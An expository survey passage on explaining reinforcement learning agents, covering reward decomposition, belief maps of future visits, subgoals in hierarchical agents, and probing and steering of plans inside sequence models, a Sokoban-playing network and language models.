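Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used reward decomposition to build a complex agent out of simpler ones, each with its own reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, adapted it to explain agents' actions. Saulières lists ten methods that explain an action by the reward it should bring, and eight of them use reward decomposition.

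Here is an example with invented numbers. The obstacle is just west of the robot, and the target is behind it.

| Action | Reach the target | Avoid the obstacle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, straight at the target | −10 | −8 | −18 |
| South, to go round | −11 | −4 | −15 |

To explain why the robot prefers south, Juozapaitis and colleagues' method subtracts one row from the other, component by component:

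Δ(s, South, West) = (−11 + 10, −4 + 8) = (−1, +4)

Going round loses 1 point for the extra distance but avoids 4 points in penalties. The totals alone would show only that south is better by 3 points.

A game agent may have ten or more kinds of reward, which makes the list of differences hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore pick out the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. If an action has advantages of 5, 3 and 1 and disadvantages totalling 4, the advantage of 5 is enough. They applied this to an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Near the landing pad, its choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the pad. The penalty for crashing should have mattered most there, but it had hardly any influence.

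### Why the components have to share an action

The agent could learn each component by ordinary Q-learning, but the results would not describe anything it could do. The correct update first finds the next action with the highest total, a⁺, and then uses that action for every component *c*:

a⁺ = argmaxₐ′ Σ Q_c(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Suppose the robot drives into the state in the table above, losing 1 point for distance and nothing for the obstacle, and rewards are not discounted. The best next action overall is south, so the update moves the target component towards −1 − 11 = −12 and the obstacle component towards 0 − 4 = −4, a total of −16. If each component used its own best next action instead, the target component would use west and the obstacle component would use south. They would move towards −11 and −4, a total of −15. The robot can't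 get −15, because it would have to take the short way and the safe way at once.

Russell and Zimdars had already pointed out that separate Q-learning leads to worse behaviour overall. Juozapaitis and colleagues give an example in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, where taking the treasure ends the run. An agent with separately trained components reached the cell directly below the treasure, then drove into the wall repeatedly until the run ended. Its component values showed why. The gold component's value for every action except taking the treasure included gold that the agent could still go and collect, although it never did.

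Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, with the shared action, a table-based agent's components converge to their correct values under the best policy, given the usual conditions for Q-learning. The grid was small enough to calculate the true component values, and the agents they trained with a shared action came very close to those values.

### An arena with two targets

Rietz and colleagues tested their method in a simulated arena 12 m square. A robot moves 0.25 m north, south, east or west at each step. It has to visit one target on the left and one on the right, in either order, and the run ends when it has come within 0.4 m of both. The arena has one obstacle, which matters mainly on the way to the left target.

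Of the two trained agents, the flat one receives the positions of the robot, the obstacle and both targets, and two flags that record which targets the robot has visited. The navigation component of its reward subtracts 10 points per step, plus an amount that grows with the distance to each unvisited target. The obstacle component subtracts points when the robot is near the obstacle, and more the closer it gets.

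The hierarchical agent follows the design of h-DQN. Its manager chooses one of 121 points on a grid as the subgoal, and its reward is higher for points that the worker can reach within ten steps. The worker receives everything the flat agent does, plus the subgoal. The navigation component of the worker's reward depends on the distance to the subgoal rather than to the targets, and the obstacle component is the same as before. The manager's reward was not split into components in this experiment, although the design would allow it.

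Both agents trained until they succeeded in 100 per cent of recent runs, so any difference in how easily a person can interpret them doesn't come from one failing at the task. But the subgoals cover only short distances. Ten steps take the robot 2.5 m, which is often too short to reach a target.

### What the flat agent's values leave open

The researchers put the trained flat agent exactly in the centre of the arena, with neither target visited. It slightly preferred east to west, and its obstacle values were very small.

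A person deciding whether to stop the robot cannot tell from these values which of two routes it will take. It may drive on to the right target, in which case the obstacle is irrelevant and the small values make sense. Or it may take one step east and then turn back towards the left target, in which case the small values look worrying, because the robot would soon have to pass the obstacle.

The researchers then changed the flag for the right target to "visited" without moving the robot. The obstacle values became noticeably larger, and the agent now preferred south. So the values depended on where the robot was going next but didn't identify the place. A person could work out that only the left target remained, but still couldn't tell from the values why the robot was going south instead of north or west.

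In a simulator, a person can find out what an action is for by letting the robot drive on, but with a real robot near an obstacle, they may have to intervene before finding out. Each action's purpose is clear when the task leaves only one sensible thing to do, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Rietz and colleagues argue that one-step explanations need added context when several different policies are equally good.

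### Moving the subgoal

For the hierarchical agent, Rietz and colleagues compared two situations that differed only in the position of the subgoal. When the obstacle lay between the robot and its subgoal, the worker's best action was south. When the obstacle was out of the way, it was east. These invented numbers follow the same pattern, with the obstacle again to the west of the robot:

| Subgoal | Action | Reach the subgoal | Avoid the obstacle | Total |
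|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, behind the obstacle | West | −10 | −8 | −18 |
| | South | −11 | −4 | **−15** |
| | East | −12 | −5 | −17 |
| East, in the open | West | −12 | −1 | −13 |
| | South | −11 | −0.4 | −11.4 |
| | East | −10 | −0.5 | **−10.5** |

With the western subgoal, the robot goes south because that saves 4 points in penalties compared with driving straight ahead. With the eastern subgoal, going south is still slightly better than going east for avoiding the obstacle, but it saves only 0.1 points, which doesn't make up for the extra point in distance.

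A reader needs both the subgoal and the component values to understand the step south. The subgoal shows that the robot was heading west, and the values show that it stepped south because of the obstacle. Someone who saw only the subgoal might think the step was a mistake.

This comparison is also a small overwriting test. Only the subgoal changed, and the robot's choice changed as a person would expect, which is better evidence of faithfulness than there is for Dot-to-Dot or Director's pictures. However, it covers only one choice of action under two subgoals. Rietz and colleagues also warn that the worker's other inputs may interfere with the subgoal's effect. The worker still receives the targets' positions and the flags, so it could learn to rely on those, as the cleaning robot relied on its battery. Training first on random subgoals makes this less likely, as it does with h-DQN.

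### Why the values can mislead

Rietz and colleagues criticize the kind of explanation they use. They call value functions "poor candidates for explanations" because a value is the expected reward under some policy, and the person reading it doesn't know which one.

Suppose the obstacle lies directly between the robot and its subgoal, and the obstacle component is close to zero. The robot may have learned to steer so well that it never gets a penalty, or it may not have learned about the penalty and be about to drive into the obstacle. A safety inspector most needs to tell these two cases apart, but the component is the same in both. The inspector can rule out the second case by assuming that the agent behaves optimally, but the inspection is supposed to test that assumption.

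In their results, the obstacle value of a step east was ten times as large with one subgoal as with the other, although the step took the robot to the same place. The −5 and −0.5 in the table above show how this can happen. With the western subgoal, the robot would have to turn round after the step and go past the obstacle, and the value includes those later penalties. Anyone who read the value as the danger of the step itself would be wrong by a factor of ten.

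Values can also keep changing after the behaviour has settled. An agent chooses the action with the highest total, so errors in the values don't affect its behaviour unless they change which action that is. If the agent in the first table had learned −5 and −10 for going south instead of −11 and −4, the total would still be −15 and the robot would still go south. But a person comparing south with west would now conclude that the robot was taking a shorter but more dangerous route, when the opposite is true. Nobody could detect that error from the success rate. Rietz and colleagues found that their worker's values kept fluctuating in the second half of training, when the manager's success rate was already satisfactory. If they had stopped training at a different moment, they might have got very different explanations for much the same behaviour.

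Some errors show up in the components. One of the spacecraft agents that Juozapaitis and colleagues trained had huge positive values for components that could only lose points. They traced this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, which had produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. They doubt anyone would have noticed the error without splitting the values into components. But it was visible only because its sign was impossible, and a wrong value with a plausible size and sign would have gone unnoticed.

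Subgoals ease these problems a little because they divide a long run into short trips. There are fewer sensible ways to drive 2 m than to visit two targets, so the reader has to assume less about the policy. But the worker's values cover only the trip to the subgoal, so they leave more out, such as an obstacle just beyond it.

The explanation depends on the grid of subgoals and the two components, which Rietz and colleagues chose by hand. A different grid would have given viewers different information. *TalkToAgent* (2025) is an attempt to automate part of this work. A language model reads the program that calculates an agent's reward, identifies meaningful components and rewrites the program to return them separately. The components then take less work to produce, but their values are no more reliable.

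Rietz and colleagues themselves judged the explanations, and they call a user study the most important future work. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) had already tested component values with non-experts, but without subgoals.

### Explaining only the larger choices

Another way to avoid the ambiguity is to explain whole actions instead of small movements. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which shares two researchers with the arena work, does this with a robot arm that picks up objects. Each of the arm's actions is a complete grasp at a chosen point in the camera image. "Grasp the blue cube" contains its subgoal, while "move left" could be the start of several different grasps. The agent learns one map of values for shape, because it should pick cubes and not bowls, and another for colour,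 because it should pick some colours before others.

In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube over a red one:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (chosen) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The blue cube is 0.540 better on colour and 0.229 worse on shape. (The paper prints the second difference as 0.279, which doesn't match its own values.) A language model turned these numbers into an explanation for the user that the blue cube was a better match for colour.

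The colour part makes sense, but the shape part is odd. Both objects are cubes, so a component that measured only shape would give them the same value. But the component estimates future reward, so despite its label it might also reflect how likely the grasp is to succeed, what the arm can pick up afterwards, or error in the estimate. The method also explains only whole grasps, so it can't explain why the arm swerved on the way to one.

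### Two routes with the same value

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proved that, in general, a person cannot work out where an agent is going from its Q-values. For an agent without a manager, Q-values therefore can't generally replace the useful context that a manager's subgoal provides.

The proof uses a tiny world. From the start, the agent can go up or down, and neither move earns anything. In the upper state, one action earns 2 points and the other earns 1, and then the run ends. The lower state offers the same two rewards. The agent can therefore earn 2 points by either route, and the value of the start is 2 whichever it intends to take. Because the intended route can't be recovered from the agent's values here, no method can always recover it from values alone. This rules out, for example, training a second model to predict an agent's future from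 the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values.

Values can fail to explain a choice even when they are not equal. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly down past four coins worth 1 point each or up to a chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying down has a value of 3.52 and flying up has a value of 3.26. A reader can't tell from these values that one route brings a steady series of small rewards and the other a single large one at the end.

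The proof is about what someone can learn from the values alone. A person who also has an accurate model of the world and knows how the agent breaks ties can simulate the policy and see where the agent goes. In Yau and colleagues' tiny world, the agent's first move is enough to show which route it will take.

But simulation shows what the agent will do, which may differ from the future its values are based on. Yau and colleagues give an example from blackjack, a card game in which a player whose cards total more than 21 loses. One of their agents learned from a small, fixed set of stored games and tended to stop taking cards too early. Its values were based on too high a chance of going over 21. Simulating its games with the real odds would show that it stopped early, but not that it had overestimated this risk.

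### Learning a map of the future

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the missing information during training. Next to its Q-values, the agent learns a "belief map", H(s, a), for each state and action. The map has one entry for every state and action in the world, which estimates how often the agent will take that action in that state from now on, with later visits discounted as usual. The update has the same form as Q-learning:

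H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1₍s,a₎ + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, and 1₍s,a₎ is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. To record where the agent has just been, this rule adds 1₍s,a₎ in place of the reward used in Q-learning.

If the map is right, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results should give the Q-value:

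Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] × R(x, b)

The sum runs over every state *x* and action *b*. Yau and colleagues proved that this equation holds after every update, not just at the end of training, if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. In the proof, both sides start at zero, and each update mixes the old and new estimates in the same proportions on both sides, so the two sides stay equal.

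Suppose that in the two-route world α is 0.5, rewards are not discounted, and the agent goes up and takes the 2-point action on its first two runs. After the first run, the value of the 2-point action is 1. Its map contains an entry of 0.5 for that action, which matches the value because 0.5 × 2 = 1. On the second run, the value of going up rises from 0 to 0.5, and its map gains an entry of 0.25 for the 2-point action, which again matches because 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The values and maps are still far from correct, but they are wrong in the same way, so the map accounts for the agent's current values even if those values are still changing.

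Yau and colleagues also tested belief maps in Dietterich's taxi world, colouring each square by how strongly the agent expected to visit it. In one state, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes that were equally good, an example of the ambiguity in their proof. In another state, the map for the second-best action showed the taxi stuck in the same square.

Belief maps get large quickly. The taxi has only 3,000 Q-values, but a full set of maps has 9 million entries (3,000 × 3,000). A neural network can learn the maps instead, but it starts from random numbers rather than zero, so the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues still got useful maps this way, but say the method suits small problems that are easy to draw. For larger ones, they suggest recording visits to a few concepts that people understand. A chess program could then explain a move by showing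 that it predicts it will pin a knight later.

The maps also don't show the order of events. Early in a taxi run, the drive to the passenger and the drive to the destination overlap, and the map becomes clear only as the taxi completes part of the journey.

### Adding the time at which things happen

Later methods restore the order. Towers and colleagues changed the output of an agent's Q-network from one number to a list of the rewards it expects at each of the next steps, with a final entry for all later rewards. In the drone example, the list for going down is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, and the list for going up is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26. They retrained existing Atari agents to produce these lists, with little loss of performance. The lists show when the agent expects rewards but not where it will be. Towers and colleagues chose to predict rewards partly because nobody had shown that maps of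 future states work in complex environments.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) leave the trained agent unchanged and train separate predictors for events that people care about. In their example, a taxi uses fuel and has a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors gave a high probability of picking up the passenger after four or five steps and completing the delivery after nine or ten. With 9 units, they predicted that the taxi would refuel first and pick up the passenger only from about step 18. These predictions show that the policy changes between 9 and 10 units, which would be hard to discover from the Q-values.

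The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out, because the predictors learn from further experience and not just from the agent's values. For the same reason, the predictors describe what the policy will do and wouldn't have revealed the blackjack agent's mistaken odds.

Because the taxi world is small, Ruggeri and colleagues could compare the predictions with exact probabilities. The average errors were tiny, but the worst prediction was off by about 0.28 for actions the policy chose and about 0.78 for actions it rejected. An answer to "why not go east instead?" may therefore be much less accurate than an answer about the action the taxi took.

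### What a subgoal adds to the map

An explicit subgoal is much smaller than any of these records. In Rietz and colleagues' arena it is a single point, and the agent has it before starting the trip. It also gives the order of visits, though only up to the next stop, whereas a belief map would show every place the robot might visit on the whole run at once.

More importantly, the worker acts on the subgoal, so a person who dislikes a subgoal can redirect the agent by replacing it. The consistency result guarantees that a belief map agrees with the values, which is a useful kind of accuracy. But the agent chooses its actions from Q without using the map, H, so editing the map would not change how the robot drives.

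The subgoal leaves out most of what the map contains. A point behind the obstacle doesn't show whether the robot will go around to the north or south, how likely it is to arrive, or where it will go afterwards. It also doesn't show why the manager chose that point.

The two records could be used together if the worker learned a belief map for each subgoal. Yau and colleagues note that their method is compatible with reward decomposition, and combining the two would help with the problem of the unknown policy. Suppose an obstacle lies between the robot and its subgoal, but the obstacle value is close to zero. If the map shows the robot going around the obstacle, the value is small because the robot expects to avoid the penalty. If the map runs straight through the squares beside the obstacle, the robot hasn't learned about the penalty.

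## Subgoals inside networks built without a hierarchy

Each agent so far has had a fixed place for its subgoal. The taxi kept a stack, h-DQN's worker received an image marking an object, and Director's manager passed 1,024 numbers to its worker. An ordinary neural network has no such place. It may still track something like a subgoal in its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, but researchers have to find it there before they can read or overwrite it.

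### Options learned from reward alone

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes an early method for learning options without giving them subgoals or intrinsic reward. The designer chooses only the number of options. The task's reward then trains each option's policy, its stopping rule, and the upper policy that picks among options.

The rule for stopping shows why such options often degenerate. At every state s′ that the agent reaches while running option *o*, option-critic compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again:

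A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

Training makes the option more likely to stop in states where A is negative and more likely to continue where A is positive. But a good upper policy nearly always picks the best option, so V is close to the highest Q-value available, and A can be at most slightly positive. Suppose continuing to walk to a door is worth 4.995 and the best alternative is worth 5. A is then about −0.005, so training makes the walk more likely to stop, even though the difference may be only estimation error. Over many updates, the options come to last fewer steps.

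Bacon and colleagues expected this, because an agent can solve any task optimally with single movements, so the reward alone gives it no reason to stick with an option. To counter this, they added 0.01 to A, which changes the −0.005 in the example to +0.005 and keeps the walk going. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) turns this idea into a "deliberation cost". *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains the cost as how much better a new option must be to replace the current one.

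Such a margin makes options last longer but doesn't give them a subgoal. If an agent stays in "option 3" for fifty steps, the reason may only be that the margin discouraged switching. Some learned options did make sense to people. When Bacon and colleagues allowed only two options in Seaquest, one specialised in going up and the other in going down, though nothing in the training favoured a split that people could name.

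### A model of other agents' moves

Methods like option-critic often produce degenerate options, according to *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025). The Google team instead looked for subgoals inside a network that had learned to imitate agents with subgoals.

The experiments used two worlds. The first is a 7-by-7 grid with four walls and eight coloured squares that the agent must visit in a certain order. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the run. The colours come in four fixed pairs, and visiting both colours of a pair in order counts as one subgoal. In the second world, a simulated four-legged ant walks to coloured squares on a 4-by-4 board. Each of the four colours is a subgoal, and the agent controls the force at each of the ant's eight joints.

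The training data came from expert agents performing tasks with three subgoals each. It included the experts' observations and actions, but not rewards or subgoals. A sequence model, the type of network behind language models, learned to predict the expert's next action from the observations and actions so far. It could also be trained to predict the next observation. This helped in the grid world, where some models trained with very little weight on predicting observations never developed usable subgoals.

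The test tasks were longer than the training tasks, with six subgoals in the grid world and four for the ant. A comparison of the task lists shows that none of the transitions between subgoals in the test tasks appeared in any training task. A model that could only replay familiar sequences would therefore go wrong after its first subgoal.

### Where a subgoal can be read and where it can be changed

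The grid-world model that Kobayashi and colleagues probed has six layers. Each layer reads a running list of 256 numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own contribution. The researchers trained a separate linear probe at each depth to identify the expert's current subgoal from this list. Accuracy was about 30 per cent in the early layers, little better than guessing among four subgoals, and jumped to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network.

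The expert's first few steps often don't reveal where it is going, which helps explain why accuracy was only 50 per cent. An expert heading for red may start with the same moves as one heading for green. The probes gave the correct subgoal a higher probability as the expert got further along.

The probes read an estimate of somebody else's subgoal. While the model processes recorded moves, it isn't going anywhere itself, and estimating where the expert is going simply helps it predict the next move. To find out whether subgoals could also direct the model's own behaviour, the researchers trained one controller for each subgoal. A controller is a matrix U that changes the residual stream *e* at a chosen layer:

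e ← e + Ue

In an invented example, *e* has only two numbers, the strength of "going to red" and the strength of "going to blue". If *e* is (0.6, 0.4), a controller for blue can move all of the first number into the second. Ue is then (−0.6, 0.6), and adding it to *e* gives (0, 1). The same controller also turns (0.2, 0.8) into (0, 1). Because the change depends on *e*, one controller can work whether red or blue was stronger at first.

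The researchers kept the sequence model fixed and switched on the controllers in the order that each test task required. The model completed a high proportion of these tasks in both worlds. This tests overwriting more strongly than the experiments on Director or the robot arms, because each controller sent the model to a different place. But the researchers had trained the controllers to produce the right moves, so the controllers' success shows that a simple change is enough to redirect the model and only suggests that the change acts on the same information that the probes read.

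Probes could read subgoals from the middle of the network almost to the end, but controllers worked best in the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues think this is because the model needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a movement. The right step towards blue depends on the walls and on which colours to avoid. Near the end of the network, the model has mostly computed that step, so changing the subgoal there has little effect on it. A controller in the last layer could change the movement directly, but it would have to work out the route in a single linear operation.

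A researcher who chooses the layer where a probe reads the subgoal best may edit the subgoal too late in the network and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

### Finding subgoals without labels

To train the controllers, someone had to label every step in the data with its subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues removed this requirement by adding a second network, the metacontroller, which produces controllers for the fixed sequence model. At each step, it does the following:

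1. An encoder proposes a code, z̃, made of eight numbers.
2. A switching unit produces a number β between 0 and 1.
3. The metacontroller mixes the proposal with the previous code: z ← β z̃ + (1 − β) z_previous.
4. A decoder turns the code *z* into a controller U, which changes the residual stream.

When β is close to 0, the model keeps the old code and continues toward the same subgoal. The new code replaces the old one when β is close to 1.

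The metacontroller is trained to make the sequence model's predictions of the expert's actions more accurate, with a penalty when the distribution of its proposals differs from a standard random distribution. The formula suggests why this training leads to long-lasting codes. When β is 0, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can leave it at the standard distribution and avoid the penalty. An informative new code incurs the penalty, so the penalty for predicting a trip to blue is smallest when the metacontroller introduces one code at the start and keeps it until the expert arrives.

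During training, the encoder also receives a summary of the whole run, including future steps. Without it, the encoder couldn't distinguish a trip to red from a trip to green when both start with the same steps. The switching unit uses only the past and present because it has to keep working after training, when the future is unknown.

The switches matched the true subgoals closely. β settled near 0 or 1, although training didn't explicitly push it there, and it jumped to 1 when the expert moved on to a new subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the division into subgoals "essentially perfect" and illustrate it with three runs from each world. In a separate analysis, they checked by hand which settings produced switches that lined up with the subgoals.

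The meaning of each code is less certain than its timing. To test the meaning, the researchers collected codes that were active when the ant reached a particular colour, then inserted them into runs with different layouts. Inserting a code at step 30 raised the share of runs in which the ant reached the intended colour from 23 to 36 per cent. For a move between two colours that never followed each other in training, the share rose from 10 to 24 per cent.

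This is a better test than the one Vezhnevets and colleagues ran in Seaquest, because the researchers decided what each code meant before they inserted it. The codes clearly had an effect, and better-chosen ones might have worked more often, since these came from noisy random samples. Still, an observer who took such a code to mean "go to blue" would have been wrong in nearly two runs out of three.

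The metacontroller found the subgoals only when the sequence model stayed fixed. When the researchers trained the two together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning. This is the other way option-critic can fail, with one option lasting from start to finish. Learning to predict moves had apparently already organised the sequence model's activations around subgoals, and joint training lost that structure.

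### Learning to choose codes

Kobayashi and colleagues then used the codes for reinforcement learning. In the test tasks, the agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. An agent that sampled its moves from the sequence model's predictions succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no rewards to learn from.

The method, "internal RL", replaces the encoder with a new policy that has no access to future steps. This policy reads the residual stream and picks a code. The sequence model then chooses every action until β passes a threshold, when the policy picks another code. The policy is in effect a manager, and the sequence model with its controller is the worker.

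This makes exploration easier because the agent has far fewer choices to get right than if it picked each move. If every code reliably led to one of the four pairs in the grid world, an agent that picked six codes at random would get the whole order right about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. The codes aren't that reliable, so this is only a rough estimate.

| Method | What the agent chooses | Result on the test tasks |
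|---|---|---|
| Internal RL | A code at each switch | High success rate |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the sequence model | Every move | Didn't learn |
| Internal RL with a switch forced at every step | A code at every step | Good start, but didn't learn |
| Internal RL after training both networks together | A code at each switch | Success close to zero |
| CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method | A code for each segment it has found | Success close to zero |

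None of the four alternatives learned either task within a million episodes. The version with forced switches had the same kind of codes and succeeded fairly often at first, but training couldn't identify which of its many choices had led to the reward. Holding a code for the length of a trip therefore helped with credit assignment as well as exploration.

For the ant, success rates are relative to the expert, which completed only about 70 per cent of the test runs. An agent that matched the expert would score 100 per cent but still fail about three runs in ten.

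An engineer can locate and overwrite the finished agent's subgoal but can't yet read it, because all they see is eight numbers and a switch. The switch is useful because it shows when the agent has changed its subgoal, but someone still has to watch the agent to work out what each eight-number code means.

### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The sequence model learned from experts whose behaviour already contained subgoals, but networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban have developed plans from reward alone. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

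The network in these studies, called a DRC, has no manager and no explicit model of the game. Its three layers run three times before each move. Its memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The network's designers had already found that it solves more puzzles when it gets extra time before its first move, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if at all. Yau and colleagues proved that Q-values can't generally reveal an agent's route, but activations may contain more information than Q-values do.

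Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, and had 160 adjustable weights. Bush and colleagues compared these probes with others that received the picture of the board instead. The probes on the network's memory did far better, so they weren't just solving the puzzle themselves. The probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps.

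To test whether the arrows affected play, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the network went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random directions of a similar size. The table gives the success rates:

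| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, using the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network. In most cases, they produced the long route about 30% of the time, though the rate varied widely between random directions. The probe's edits produced it much more often, and in the examples Bush and colleagues illustrated, the other arrows changed to fit the new route. This is good evidence that the agent follows the plan the probe reads, at least on 200 simple levels of each type.

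### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

A probe can be accurate even when the information it reads plays no part in the network's choice. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested for this on standard hard levels. They trained several probes, then edited the activations to change each probe's output and checked whether the network's next move changed to match. The F1 score in the table measures how accurately a probe reads, from 0 to 100.

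| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For the best case, the researchers allowed for the network's resistance to bad moves by trying all three alternative directions and counting a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the puzzle. The box probe also correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead.

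The next box is the closest thing here to an ordinary subgoal, since a person would naturally describe the plan as "take this box to that target, then fetch the next one". The probe reads the next box slightly better than it reads the player's direction, yet editing the network's representation of the next box almost never changes the move. The network seems to store its plan as directions on squares, and the next box may be just a fact that follows from them. Displaying the probe's output would therefore give a readable subgoal that was often correct but hardly affected the network.

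A network may still use the information even when an edit to it fails. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the memory only at the square where the box, target or player was, so the rest of the memory still held the old plan, and the conflict may have disrupted the network's behavior. When they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan. Bush and colleagues edited whole routes at every step, on levels designed to offer a choice, which may be partly why their edits to the player's route worked so much more often.

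The problem may also lie in the probes. Suppose that one number in the network, *a*, causes a push to the left, and another, *b*, rises and falls with *a* but has no effect on the push. A probe that reads 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* is as accurate as one that reads *a* alone. To raise its answer from 0 to 1 with the smallest possible edit, a researcher would add about 0.29 to *a* and 1.18 to *b*. Most of the change would go to *b*, so the push might not happen.

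In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that this had happened. They inspected every channel (one number per square of the board) and found that many correspond to a single direction of movement. A high value in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The earlier probes had combined these path channels with others that were only correlated with the plan. Editing the channels directly worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for boxes, slightly better than the probe's best case, and in 53.2 per cent for the player, up from 20.7 per cent. The success rate for the player was still lower because its channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

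The researchers also erased the information the channels carried from one moment to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the rate of solved puzzles, compared with a 10.5 per cent drop for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3 per cent drop.

In 2024, the team found no mechanism for choosing between rival plans and had little confidence in that result. Their closer reading in 2025 found connections through which the stronger of two paths suppresses the weaker one. When they cut these connections in a level with two equally good routes, both paths stayed active.

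### Intentions attributed from behaviour alone

All these methods require access to the network's activations, which the owner of a commercial system may not give. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) attributes intentions to an agent using only a full or partial record of its actions and the states it passed through.

The person who wants the explanation first chooses the terms that describe a state, such as "the soup is ready". The method then counts how often the agent takes each action in each kind of state and what happens next, and draws the results as a graph. The person also proposes desires that the agent might have, such as delivering soup. The method uses the graph to calculate how strongly the agent intends to fulfil each desire at any moment. It can then be used to explain what the agent wants to do now, how it plans to do it,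 and why it would take a certain action.

The user can judge the result by two measures: reliability, which is whether an explanation is true of the agent's behaviour, and interpretability, which is whether the user can understand and use it. These tend to conflict, and a setting called commitment lets the user trade one for the other. If the agent often seems to have no intention, the user can look at the states where this happens and propose another desire.

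These intentions are readable because the user chooses the words for them. They may also predict the agent's behavior well. But they can't pass the overwriting test, since the graph isn't part of the agent and editing it doesn't change what the agent does. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing an intention may not be strictly correct, but they defend it as useful, just as it is when people explain one another's actions.

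The Sokoban network learned to get more computing time by walking. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the plan in the network's memory improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they made the player wait for six steps at the beginning, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. To an outside observer, the circles look like mistakes, because each step slightly reduces the reward. A policy graph could record them, and its user might guess that the network was gaining time to compute, but confirming that guess required access to the plan.

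### From small networks to large ones

The main results come from small networks in simple environments. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters, and the sequence models have only a few layers. The tasks in Kobayashi and colleagues' study divide clearly into a few subgoals that the researchers knew in advance, so they could check the switches against those subgoals. The metacontroller also worked better when the expert data were cleaner. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about the size of their method's advantage and name larger models as the next step.

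Studies from 2026 have looked for hidden plans in language models, but the plan is usually a word the model will write soon, not a subgoal for an agent. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if something inside it causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before that word to fit it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a".

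Among Qwen-3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, planning increased with size. The models that planned had internal features for the later word, and these features caused them to choose "an" before it. In rhyming couplets, models often settled on a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. These much larger networks therefore show something similar to the effect found in small agents, but over a much shorter distance than a 50-step Sokoban plan.

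Probes have the same problem in language models. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) warns that when a probe can read a future event in a story, the model may merely be anticipating the event, or the information may be useful for the current word. The study therefore measures what a probe can read separately from what steering can change.

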